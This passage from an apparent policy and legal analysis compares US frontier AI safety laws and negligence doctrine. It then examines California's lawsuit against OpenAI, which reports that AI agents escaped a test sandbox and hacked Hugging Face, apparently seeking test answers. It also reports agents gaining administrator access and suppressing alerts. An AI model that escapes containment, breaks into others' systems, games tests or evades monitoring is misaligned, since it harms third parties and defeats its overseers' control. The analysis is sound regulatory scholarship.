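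In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose its targets and did not discuss its duty of care. He thought that regulating models by their cost and size could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted a law based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, nevertheless has no duty of care.

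### What New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), which both houses passed in June 2025, was shorter and more open-ended. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could ask for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The Act listed no factors for courts to consider and did not direct any agency to write guidance.

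The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, classifies the deployment ban as strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. This is partly right, because a developer that tested with great care and still misjudged its model would have broken the ban. But whether a risk is unreasonable depends on its size, the cost of reducing it and the model's benefits to the public, and courts weigh the same factors when deciding whether someone was careless.

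In the message where she complained about the bill's lack of specificity, Governor Hochul also wrote that she had agreed with the legislature to require published frameworks "with standardized criteria" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). According to City & State New York (2025), she had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53.

The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article. It removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards, the deployment ban, and a requirement to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. In one respect, however, the new wording is broader. The 2025 text had held a developer responsible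 for harm done by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence". Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amendments eliminated both phrases. Their replacement, "materially contribute", now helps to define a risk that developers must describe and report.

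A developer must now explain how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model, but the Act does not require the mitigations to be adequate. The Act refers to a duty of care only in the legislature's findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The new state office could have answered Hochul's complaint by writing rules that spelled out the duties, but the legislature deleted the duties that most needed clarifying. CSIS found a similar pattern across the states: the most burdensome proposals failed, and laws that mirror what companies already do passed.

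### The Hand formula

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. "Reasonable care" gets its content from the question of breach, which a jury usually decides by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person in the same situation.

The best-known account of how careful that person is comes from a case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew was shifting barges in New York harbour when a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. Had he been aboard, he could have called for pumps in time to save her. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving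 the barge empty. He wrote that the answer depended on the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that in wartime, with tugs constantly moving barges about the harbour, it was fair to expect someone aboard during the working day.

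Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would reduce the chance that a model causes $1 billion of harm to 0.5%. Whether a developer may leave it out depends on the chance of harm without it.

| Chance of the harm without the safeguard | Reduction in the chance | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the safeguard | Is leaving it out negligent? |
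|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 points | $25 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 2.5% | 2 points | $20 million | $20 million | Break-even |
| 1% | 0.5 points | $5 million | $20 million | No |

The company, the safeguard and the harm are the same in each row, but the verdict changes with the starting probability. Nobody can measure that probability well because the harm has never happened.

A clean safety record is limited evidence of low risk. If the chance of disaster is 1% per release, developers have an 82% chance of getting through 20 comparable releases without one. If it is 3%, they still have a 54% chance. A juror who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be only 60% confident in the lower one after 20 safe releases. Rejecting the 3% figure at the usual 5% significance level would take about 100 safe releases. At the 24 releases a year assumed earlier for six companies,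 that would take about four years, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the new ones.

The cost of a safeguard is hard to measure too. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some from vaccine researchers. If their lost work is worth $10 million, the filter's true cost is $30 million, and leaving it out is no longer negligent even at a starting chance of 3%.

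For the largest harms, the formula is less sensitive to some disagreements about probability. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the safeguard is worth buying whether the starting chance is 1% or 3%, since it would prevent at least $500 million of expected harm. But the dispute would then be over much smaller probabilities. An expert who put the starting chance at one in a million would value the safeguard at no more than $100,000, while another who put it at one in a thousand could value it at up to $100 million, and neither could prove the other wrong.

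Hand himself conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that only the cost of care could ever be put into numbers, and often not even that. Richard Posner, the formula's leading advocate, wrote as a judge in 1987 that juries might for many years have to make rough judgements of reasonableness without measuring anything. Most trial judges never mention the formula to jurors, and it is more useful as a list of what lawyers should argue about.

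### What the rest of the industry does

Courts often look at industry custom instead of calculating whether a precaution's benefits justify its burden. If five of six frontier developers screen their models' answers for help with biological weapons, the sixth will have trouble convincing a jury that screening was too expensive or did not work.

Following custom does not always protect a defendant. In March 1928 the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter. Neither of these two had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a cheap and available device, so courts must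 in the end decide what care requires.

A court could therefore find that all six AI developers had been careless. This would be easiest if the precaution, like a radio receiver, was already on sale and cost little compared with the value of the cargo. Most safeguards for frontier models are less like that, because the developers invent many of them. An outsider who says that a better safeguard was available may have to show that it would have worked on a model the outsider has never handled. In practice, courts would probably hold a lagging company to its rivals' standard much more often than they would require the whole industry to do better.

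SB 1047 gave industry custom less weight as it was amended. The March draft required developers without a positive safety determination to implement "industry best practices" along with official guidance, so one company's improvement could have become binding on the others. By August, developers only had to consider such practices, and a comparison with rivals' protocols was one of four factors. The final version is closer to *The T.J. Hooper*, and it gives companies less reason to worry that adopting a good safeguard will commit the whole industry to it.

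### Broken rules and expert witnesses

A statute can also supply the content of reasonable care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that a man who drove his buggy after dark without the lights that a statute required was negligent, and that the jury had no power to excuse him. A claimant who relies on such a statute must normally show that it was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the claimant.

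The effect of a breach varies by state. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which defendants can rebut by showing they did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. In New York, breaking a state statute that sets a specific safety duty is negligence in itself, but breaking a regulation is only some evidence of negligence. A safety requirement from New York's new AI office would therefore carry less weight in a private lawsuit than the same requirement in the Act.

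Even New York's courts make exceptions. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit a brother and sister who were walking on the side of a highway that the statute prohibited, because traffic was much heavier on the other side. The court refused to treat them as negligent, since obeying the statute would have put them in more danger. Obeying a rule also doesn't prove that someone was careful. The driver doing 50 in fog on black ice is negligent even though he is within the speed limit.

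The state AI laws contain few rules of this kind. Failing to publish a framework or filing an incident report late will rarely cause an injury. The most likely candidate is the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. If a court presumed that a developer was careless because it breached its framework, a company that had promised a great deal could be worse off than one that had promised little. A court might well decline to presume this, since the legislatures left enforcement to their attorneys general.

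Jurors know from experience what careful driving looks like, but they have no experience of testing AI models, so the claimant would normally need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable, considering factors such as whether anyone has tested it, its error rate and how widely specialists accept it. An estimate of the chance that a model will help a terrorist would be hard to defend on error rate, because there are no past disasters to check it against. If the judge excludes the estimate, the claimant, who has to prove the case, may lose without the jury hearing it.

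Many of the people best qualified to testify work for the developers or own shares in them. Good records would help an independent expert. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The amended New York law requires developers to publish summaries of risk assessments and their results, which are much less useful to someone trying to show that a test was badly designed.

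### The driver who had to get out and look

Judges can also turn a standard into a rule themselves. Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended this in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought a judge who had seen many juries decide similar cases should eventually be able to state what careful people do and stop asking juries. He later had the chance to try this as a Supreme Court justice.

*Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927) arose after a train killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a crossing in Ohio. A building hid the line until he was about 20 feet from the rails. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and the train was doing at least 60. Under the law of the time, a victim whose own carelessness contributed to an accident could recover nothing, so the case depended on what a careful driver would have done. Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no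 train was near must stop and get out of his vehicle to look. He acknowledged that juries usually decided what care required, but he thought that when the standard was clear, courts should lay it down once and for all.

Six and a half years later the Court heard *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora drove his truck up to a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where standing freight cars hid the main track. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove forward slowly into the path of a passenger train. The lower courts applied the *Goodman* rule and decided against him without letting the jury decide, because he had not got out of the truck.

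Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out was often useless. By the time the driver had walked back, climbed in and started the truck, a train that had been out of sight could be at the crossing. Getting out could also be dangerous, because he might leave his truck where another train would hit it. Cardozo warned judges to be careful about turning standards of behaviour into rules of law, especially when the rule did not come from what people ordinarily do. The Court limited Goodman and left such questions to juries, and Pokora got his trial.

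Holmes's rule failed although crossing accidents were common and every judge knew what a railway crossing was. He had generalised from one truck at one crossing and required a precaution that few drivers took. A court hearing the first case about a frontier model would know much less. If it held that the developer should have run a particular test, later courts might treat that test as the definition of reasonable care even after it became obsolete. Until a higher court changed the rule, people harmed by a model that had passed the test might lose their cases, as drivers did after Goodman.

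*Pokora* is weaker evidence against rules written by legislators or agencies than against rules made by courts. Legislators and agencies can hear from many companies before they decide, whereas a court mostly has the facts of the case in front of it. They can also correct a bad rule without waiting for someone to be injured and appeal.

### Judging after the disaster

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on negligence judgments in "Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante" (1995). They described a city that could pay for a bridge operator through the winter to guard against flooding. Of the volunteers who had to decide in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. An instruction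 warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

A bias of that size could easily change the outcome of the worked example above. Before release, a company might correctly estimate the chance of harm at 1% and leave out the $20 million safeguard. After a disaster, a jury would only have to believe that the chance had been above 2.5% to find the company negligent. Companies that expect this may take more care than society needs, as the economic model of vague standards predicts when courts are fairly predictable.

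Courts have some protection against hindsight. American rules of evidence generally stop claimants from proving negligence by showing that the defendant added a safeguard after the accident. Documents written before a model's release are better evidence of what was foreseeable than anyone's memory, which is a good reason for laws to require them. SB 1047's factors would have directed a court's attention to such documents.

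The surest protection against hindsight is for a court to act before anyone is hurt. SB 1047's August amendments made this harder. Calvin explains that they addressed concerns about premature enforcement by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This spared companies fines for harmless mistakes, but in most of the remaining cases judges would have already known that harm had occurred.

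### Few cases and slow courts

Courts will have few chances to clarify the duty, because there are so few large developers and many lawsuits end before a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company's safeguards had been reasonable.

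The decisions that do come will be late. The *T.J. Hooper* lost its barge in March 1928, and the appeals court ruled in July 1932. That delay did little harm, because carrying a radio receiver was still sensible. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall more than a hundredfold over the same period, and the safeguards in dispute might no longer exist.

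Judges already decide what care companies should take with dangerous chemicals, medical devices and customers' data, and courts can apply much of that reasoning to frontier AI. A developer that ignored a written warning from its own engineers would probably lose under any of these bodies of law. Cases about ordinary harms from chatbots will also settle some general questions, such as whether a developer owes a duty to people who never used its product. They will provide much less guidance on how to test a model's capabilities with pathogens.

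SB 1047's yearly state guidance would have partly remedied the delay, since an agency can publish advice whether or not anyone sues. Without something similar, a general duty of care would be useful mainly against gross failures, where the breach is clear without precedent. California's pending suit against OpenAI may give a court its first chance to interpret the open wording of a frontier AI law.

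### Fair notice

The US Constitution forbids punishment under a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, but courts rarely strike down words like "unreasonable risk" on this ground. A developer might object that it is unfair to punish a company for failing a test that nobody had defined. Holmes answered this objection in *Nash v. United States* (1913), where he observed that a person's fate often depends on estimating a matter of degree as a jury will later estimate it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it required judges to assess the risk of an imaginary typical crime, but added that it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Courts are also more tolerant of vague wording when the penalty is civil and the defendant is a business that can pay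 for advice.

The closest precedent is a computer security case. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Wyndham under a statute that prohibits "unfair" practices. Wyndham argued that it had no notice of what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015. The court reasoned that the statute called for a comparison of costs and benefits, and that a company hacked for the second and third time should have realised its security might fail that comparison. The commission had also published advice and earlier complaints describing the failures it considered unfair.

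An AI developer would have a better argument than Wyndham that it lacked fair notice if officials had never published advice and the developer had suffered no earlier incident. Guidance is again an easy solution, because it can give notice without binding anyone to a rule.

A general standard causes more trouble in a court order than in a statute. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court refused to enforce an order that told a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A person who disobeys such an order can face heavy penalties, and the court thought nobody could tell from the wording what would violate it. If a state sued a developer for lacking appropriate safeguards and won, the court's order would have to specify the safeguards, which would mean making a rule for one company.

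### What tort law already requires

The blogger Zvi observed in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is already the default in common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. California also has the duty in a statute, Section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed that section as existing law. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text both expressly left other legal duties in force. On this view, adding or removing a reasonable-care requirement in an AI statute changes nothing.

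The argument that SB 1047 would have added little to existing negligence law is strongest for the wording of the duty. A jury would have reached the same verdict under the bill's "reasonable care" as under section 1714's "ordinary care". The bill's four factors would have helped a little by telling developers what evidence to keep, but a good lawyer could have persuaded a judge to consider all of them without the bill.

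SB 1047 would have made more difference to who could sue, and when. An ordinary negligence claim requires an injured person who can prove what caused the injury. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt, and could have asked a judge to order the company to stop. The bill also required a protocol, tests and records before release, while tort law requires no such documentation from a company that has not been sued. New York's 2025 ban would have applied to a dangerous deployment on the day it happened.

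Tort law also does not cover some financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A cyberattack that shut down a payment network for a week might cost businesses billions of dollars without damaging any property. Under that precedent, most of them probably could not recover from the AI developer in negligence, however careless it had been, and would have to rely on a statute that let them or the attorney general sue.

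## California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of open-ended law

California's attorney general can sue a company over dangerous or dishonest business practices without waiting for a victim to bring a negligence case. Attorney General Rob Bonta used that power against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He relied on two general laws, one dating from 1872, although SB 53 had been in force since January.

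The suit concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that work through a task over many steps without asking a person each time. They had fewer safeguards than usual and ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the outside. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced its agents' part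 in it on July 21.

### Why SB 53 may not have covered the attack

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Does not fit |
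| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there is no known injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the episode must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

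Only the deception category can apply when nobody is hurt, and its wording is the most open. Exploiting a flaw to escape a sandbox is not obviously deception. The exclusion for tests probably does not help OpenAI, which designed the test to elicit hacking, but not hacking of its own controls. Someone would then have to judge whether the episode showed an increase in catastrophic risk, and the statute gives no baseline for that comparison. A company could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

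All four categories also require a frontier model, so they exclude models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed that threshold for leaving the attack outside regulation. His claim is hard to check because it depends on training totals that OpenAI, like most commercial developers, does not usually publish. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. If only the unreleased model exceeded the threshold, whether SB 53 applied could depend on which model was running which agent.

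The definition of a frontier model may also exclude a model that is partway through its training run, even if OpenAI is already letting it act as an agent. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much computing power.

Even with a lower compute threshold, the July attack would have been reportable only if it fit the deception category. The legislature deliberately narrowed the other categories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists, among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns, one that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower provisions are broader, because they protect a frontier developer's safety staff who report catastrophic risks from foundation models of any size.

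The reporting deadlines also have a weakness, because both the 15 days and the 24 hours start only when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. If so, a company that monitored its agents badly would have had more time after the attack to report it than one that caught them at once. The public also cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The first yearly summary, with companies' names removed, is due from January 1, 2027.

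SB 53 could still apply because it requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were in the framework and the model was above the law's threshold, breaking them would violate SB 53 even though nobody was hurt.

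### The complaint

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may name later. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

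The title page does not cite SB 53. The state could still invoke the frontier law under the Unfair Competition Law, because the word "unlawful" in that statute lets a plaintiff sue over violations of most other laws. The court will have to decide whether SB 53 covered the attack only if the state does so. SB 53 does not bar the other claims, since its duties are "cumulative" with those under other law. Attorneys general elsewhere have also looked to general statutes. In a letter quoted by City & State Pennsylvania, a coalition of them told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws.

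In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of:

- removing protections from models it knew to be dangerous and testing them in a sandbox with exploitable flaws
- ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources
- assuring the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight
- continuing to test after evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models
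- withholding details of other incidents from the state's investigators

The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Most of the 80 may not have been attacks, but the complaint describes several in detail, including unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June 2026 and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems. No court has tested these allegations.

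The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and civil penalties. It also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What the judge would have to decide

Neither law contains the words "adequate safeguards". The phrase is close to Bonta's description of what OpenAI lacked, and the judge would have to connect it to words such as "unfair" and "nuisance".

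The state could win its deception claim without defining adequate safeguards. The judge would compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what it did, and decide whether the statements were likely to mislead people. The state would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, whereas SB 53's ban on false statements has an exception for good faith. But a ruling on deception would establish only that the sandbox was less secure than OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI could avoid the same liability in future by building a better sandbox or by claiming less about its security.

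The state also claims that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. California's computer crime statute applies to a person who does this "knowingly". If the state relies on that statute, the judge would have to decide whether a company acts knowingly when its software breaks into a computer and no employee notices.

Unfairness and nuisance claims lead the judge to look more directly at the safeguards. Many California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. Nuisance law involves a similar comparison, because an interference with the public must be both substantial and unreasonable. The result depends heavily on how the judge describes the practice. Testing whether a model can hack is useful, since a company cannot guard against an ability it has not measured. Testing the model without proper monitoring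 is much harder to defend, because monitoring would preserve most of the benefit. The state has chosen the narrower description and argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI can reply that the actual harm was small. Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets, so the state's case rests largely on what might happen next. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* says the complaint raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. A court can stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but it needs some reason to think the harm is likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood.

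The judge must also decide whether enough people are affected. Hugging Face is one company, but the state argues that a future escape could endanger almost anything that runs on a computer or uses the internet. On that reasoning, many serious security failures at large software companies would be public nuisances, a result a judge may hesitate to accept.

What OpenAI knew beforehand will also matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models "knowingly", and points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI has called the July attack unprecedented, which may help it argue that it could not have expected this particular failure.

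OpenAI could also argue that the legislature has already dealt with the subject. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted. The legislature considered loss of control when it wrote SB 53, and decided that companies need not report every case in which nobody is hurt. But the court also distinguished between permitting conduct and merely failing to prohibit it, and SB 53 expressly preserves other legal duties. The argument is therefore weak in law, though it has some force as a political complaint, because Bonta is asking a judge for safeguards that SB 53 leaves each company to choose for itself.

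California judges sometimes decline to hear Unfair Competition Law cases that would make them act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court left a dispute over nursing home staffing to the state's health department. OpenAI would have trouble relying on that decision because no California agency has comparable power over AI model testing.

A judge would probably decide the main questions without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in government suits for injunctions and penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, partly because the law's standards are broad. The outcome could therefore be more informative than a negligence verdict, because the judge can be required to give reasons, which juries usually do not give.

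### Counting violations

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as much, at $1 million per violation, which the legislature cut from $10 million in 2025. But the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, and the Unfair Competition Law does not define the term. The table uses an invented number of misled users to show the most that two defendants could owe if a judge held both liable for every violation.

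| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action that Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian whom OpenAI's statements misled | 1 million | $5 billion |

The $2,500 penalty is a rule, but it applies to each "violation", an undefined term, and how courts count violations can change the total a millionfold. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about the marketing of surgical mesh, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation, or roughly 240,000 misleading communications. The state therefore has more to gain financially from the deception claim, where it can count people or messages, than from proving that the sandbox was unsafe.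 SB 53 also leaves "violation" undefined, but it limits penalties to a short list of failures, so there are fewer things to count.

### An injunction as a rulebook for one company

Money would matter less than an order telling OpenAI how to run its tests. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could not just order "secure" environments, because that order, like the one in *LabMD*, would be too vague to enforce. The lawyers would have to propose specific terms, and the judge would end up writing rules. These examples are invented, but the episodes come from the complaint and from press accounts of it.

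| Possible term | How it would have helped | Where it would fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used for testing must have no route to the internet | It forbids the route the agents used in July | Some harmless tests need the web, and agents could still attack OpenAI's internal systems |
| Software must raise an alert within five minutes of an escape | OpenAI would have known of the July escape days earlier | On September 20 OpenAI allegedly detected an escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours |
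| Every alert must stop the run automatically | The September run would have ended at once | False alarms would interrupt harmless work, and OpenAI has reported that agents could suppress alerts |

The internet term would have added less than it seems to. OpenAI already described its testing environment as isolated but failed to isolate it. A rule requiring isolation would have punished that failure without showing OpenAI how to avoid it. The automatic stop is a better candidate for a rule because an outsider can test whether it works.

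Nuisance law lets a judge forbid particular defendants to do things that are ordinarily lawful. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred named gang members from appearing together in public in a four-block neighbourhood of San Jose. A judge could likewise forbid OpenAI to run a kind of test that remained legal for its rivals.

The wording would also affect when an order took effect. In California, an order to do something new is generally suspended while the defendant appeals, but an order to stop doing something is not. An order that "OpenAI must install an automatic stop" might therefore have no effect for years, while an order that "OpenAI must not test models with reduced safeguards unless an automatic stop is running" would be more likely to apply immediately. Judges look at what an order does as well as how it reads, so phrasing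 it as a prohibition would not always keep it in force during an appeal.

An injunction is easier to revise than a statute, because either side can ask the judge to change it when the facts change materially. The judge would need expert advice each time, and OpenAI would know far more than anyone else in the courtroom. The state would at least gain the power to demand documents and question employees under oath, which matters because Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

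OpenAI already has some obligations that apply to no other company. When Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The July attack happened despite this agreement, and a committee that reviews models may do little to prevent a fault in the company's testing environment.

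### OpenAI's reply

In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he also said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

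NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. This is a weak legal defence for OpenAI, because an attorney general can choose which company to sue and, as the court held in *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless. It may even help the state, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when other laboratories have noticed it too, although much of that evidence came to light only after July.

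Pusateri's point is much stronger as a criticism of making policy through lawsuits. If every major developer has the same problem, an order against one leaves the others free to run the same tests and puts that company at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how safe it is. The remedy is a rule for the whole industry, which Bonta cannot write.

Some nonprofit groups have tried to sue several AI companies at once. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves. The court could therefore dismiss the broader suit without considering whether any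 company's safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's improvements since July could matter more in court than its complaint about fairness, because California judges do not normally grant an injunction against conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to recur. The state's best answer is the escape on September 20, which happened after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. OpenAI can reply that its monitors caught the agent within minutes, which they had failed to do in July. Whether the judge grants an injunction may therefore depend on how much the safeguards have improved, and the judge would need some measure of adequacy to decide.

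### How far a ruling would reach

Bonta sued about four months after the attack, without needing new legislation. An 1872 law has no compute threshold and does not require a company to decide whether it has had a critical safety incident. That flexibility did not prevent the attack. Both laws were in force when OpenAI designed its tests, but neither specified what its engineers should build.

If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case, the decision on that request will probably be the first important ruling. The judge would assume that the state's allegations are true and decide only whether they could amount to a nuisance or an unfair practice. A ruling for the state would confirm that open-ended law can reach the testing of AI models, but would not settle what safeguards OpenAI needed. If the state asked for a preliminary injunction, the judge might have to consider specific safeguards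 much earlier, though on limited evidence and without making a final decision.

Even a complete victory at trial would directly bind only OpenAI. California trial court decisions are not precedent for other courts, so the reasoning would bind Anthropic or Google only if an appeals court adopted it in a published opinion. That can take many years. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, the appeals court ruled in 2017, and the companies settled in 2019.

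A settlement could come much sooner than a ruling. OpenAI might agree to detailed testing rules to end the suit, perhaps without admitting wrongdoing. The public would then have a list of safeguards that one company had accepted, but no ruling on whether the law required them.

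## Codes of practice, company frameworks and auditors as sources of detailed rules

If California wins its case against OpenAI, a judge will write safety rules for one company after an attack. Frontier AI laws mostly try to have the details written before anyone is hurt, by people who know more about AI than a judge does. The legislature states a duty in general terms, and the drafters of a code, the company itself or an outside auditor turn it into instructions that an engineer can follow.

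### Management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave this arrangement its usual name in "Management-Based Regulation" (2003). Under management-based regulation, the regulator requires each company to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them, and keep records showing that it followed the procedures. A regulator can instead prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a maximum weight of soot per hour.

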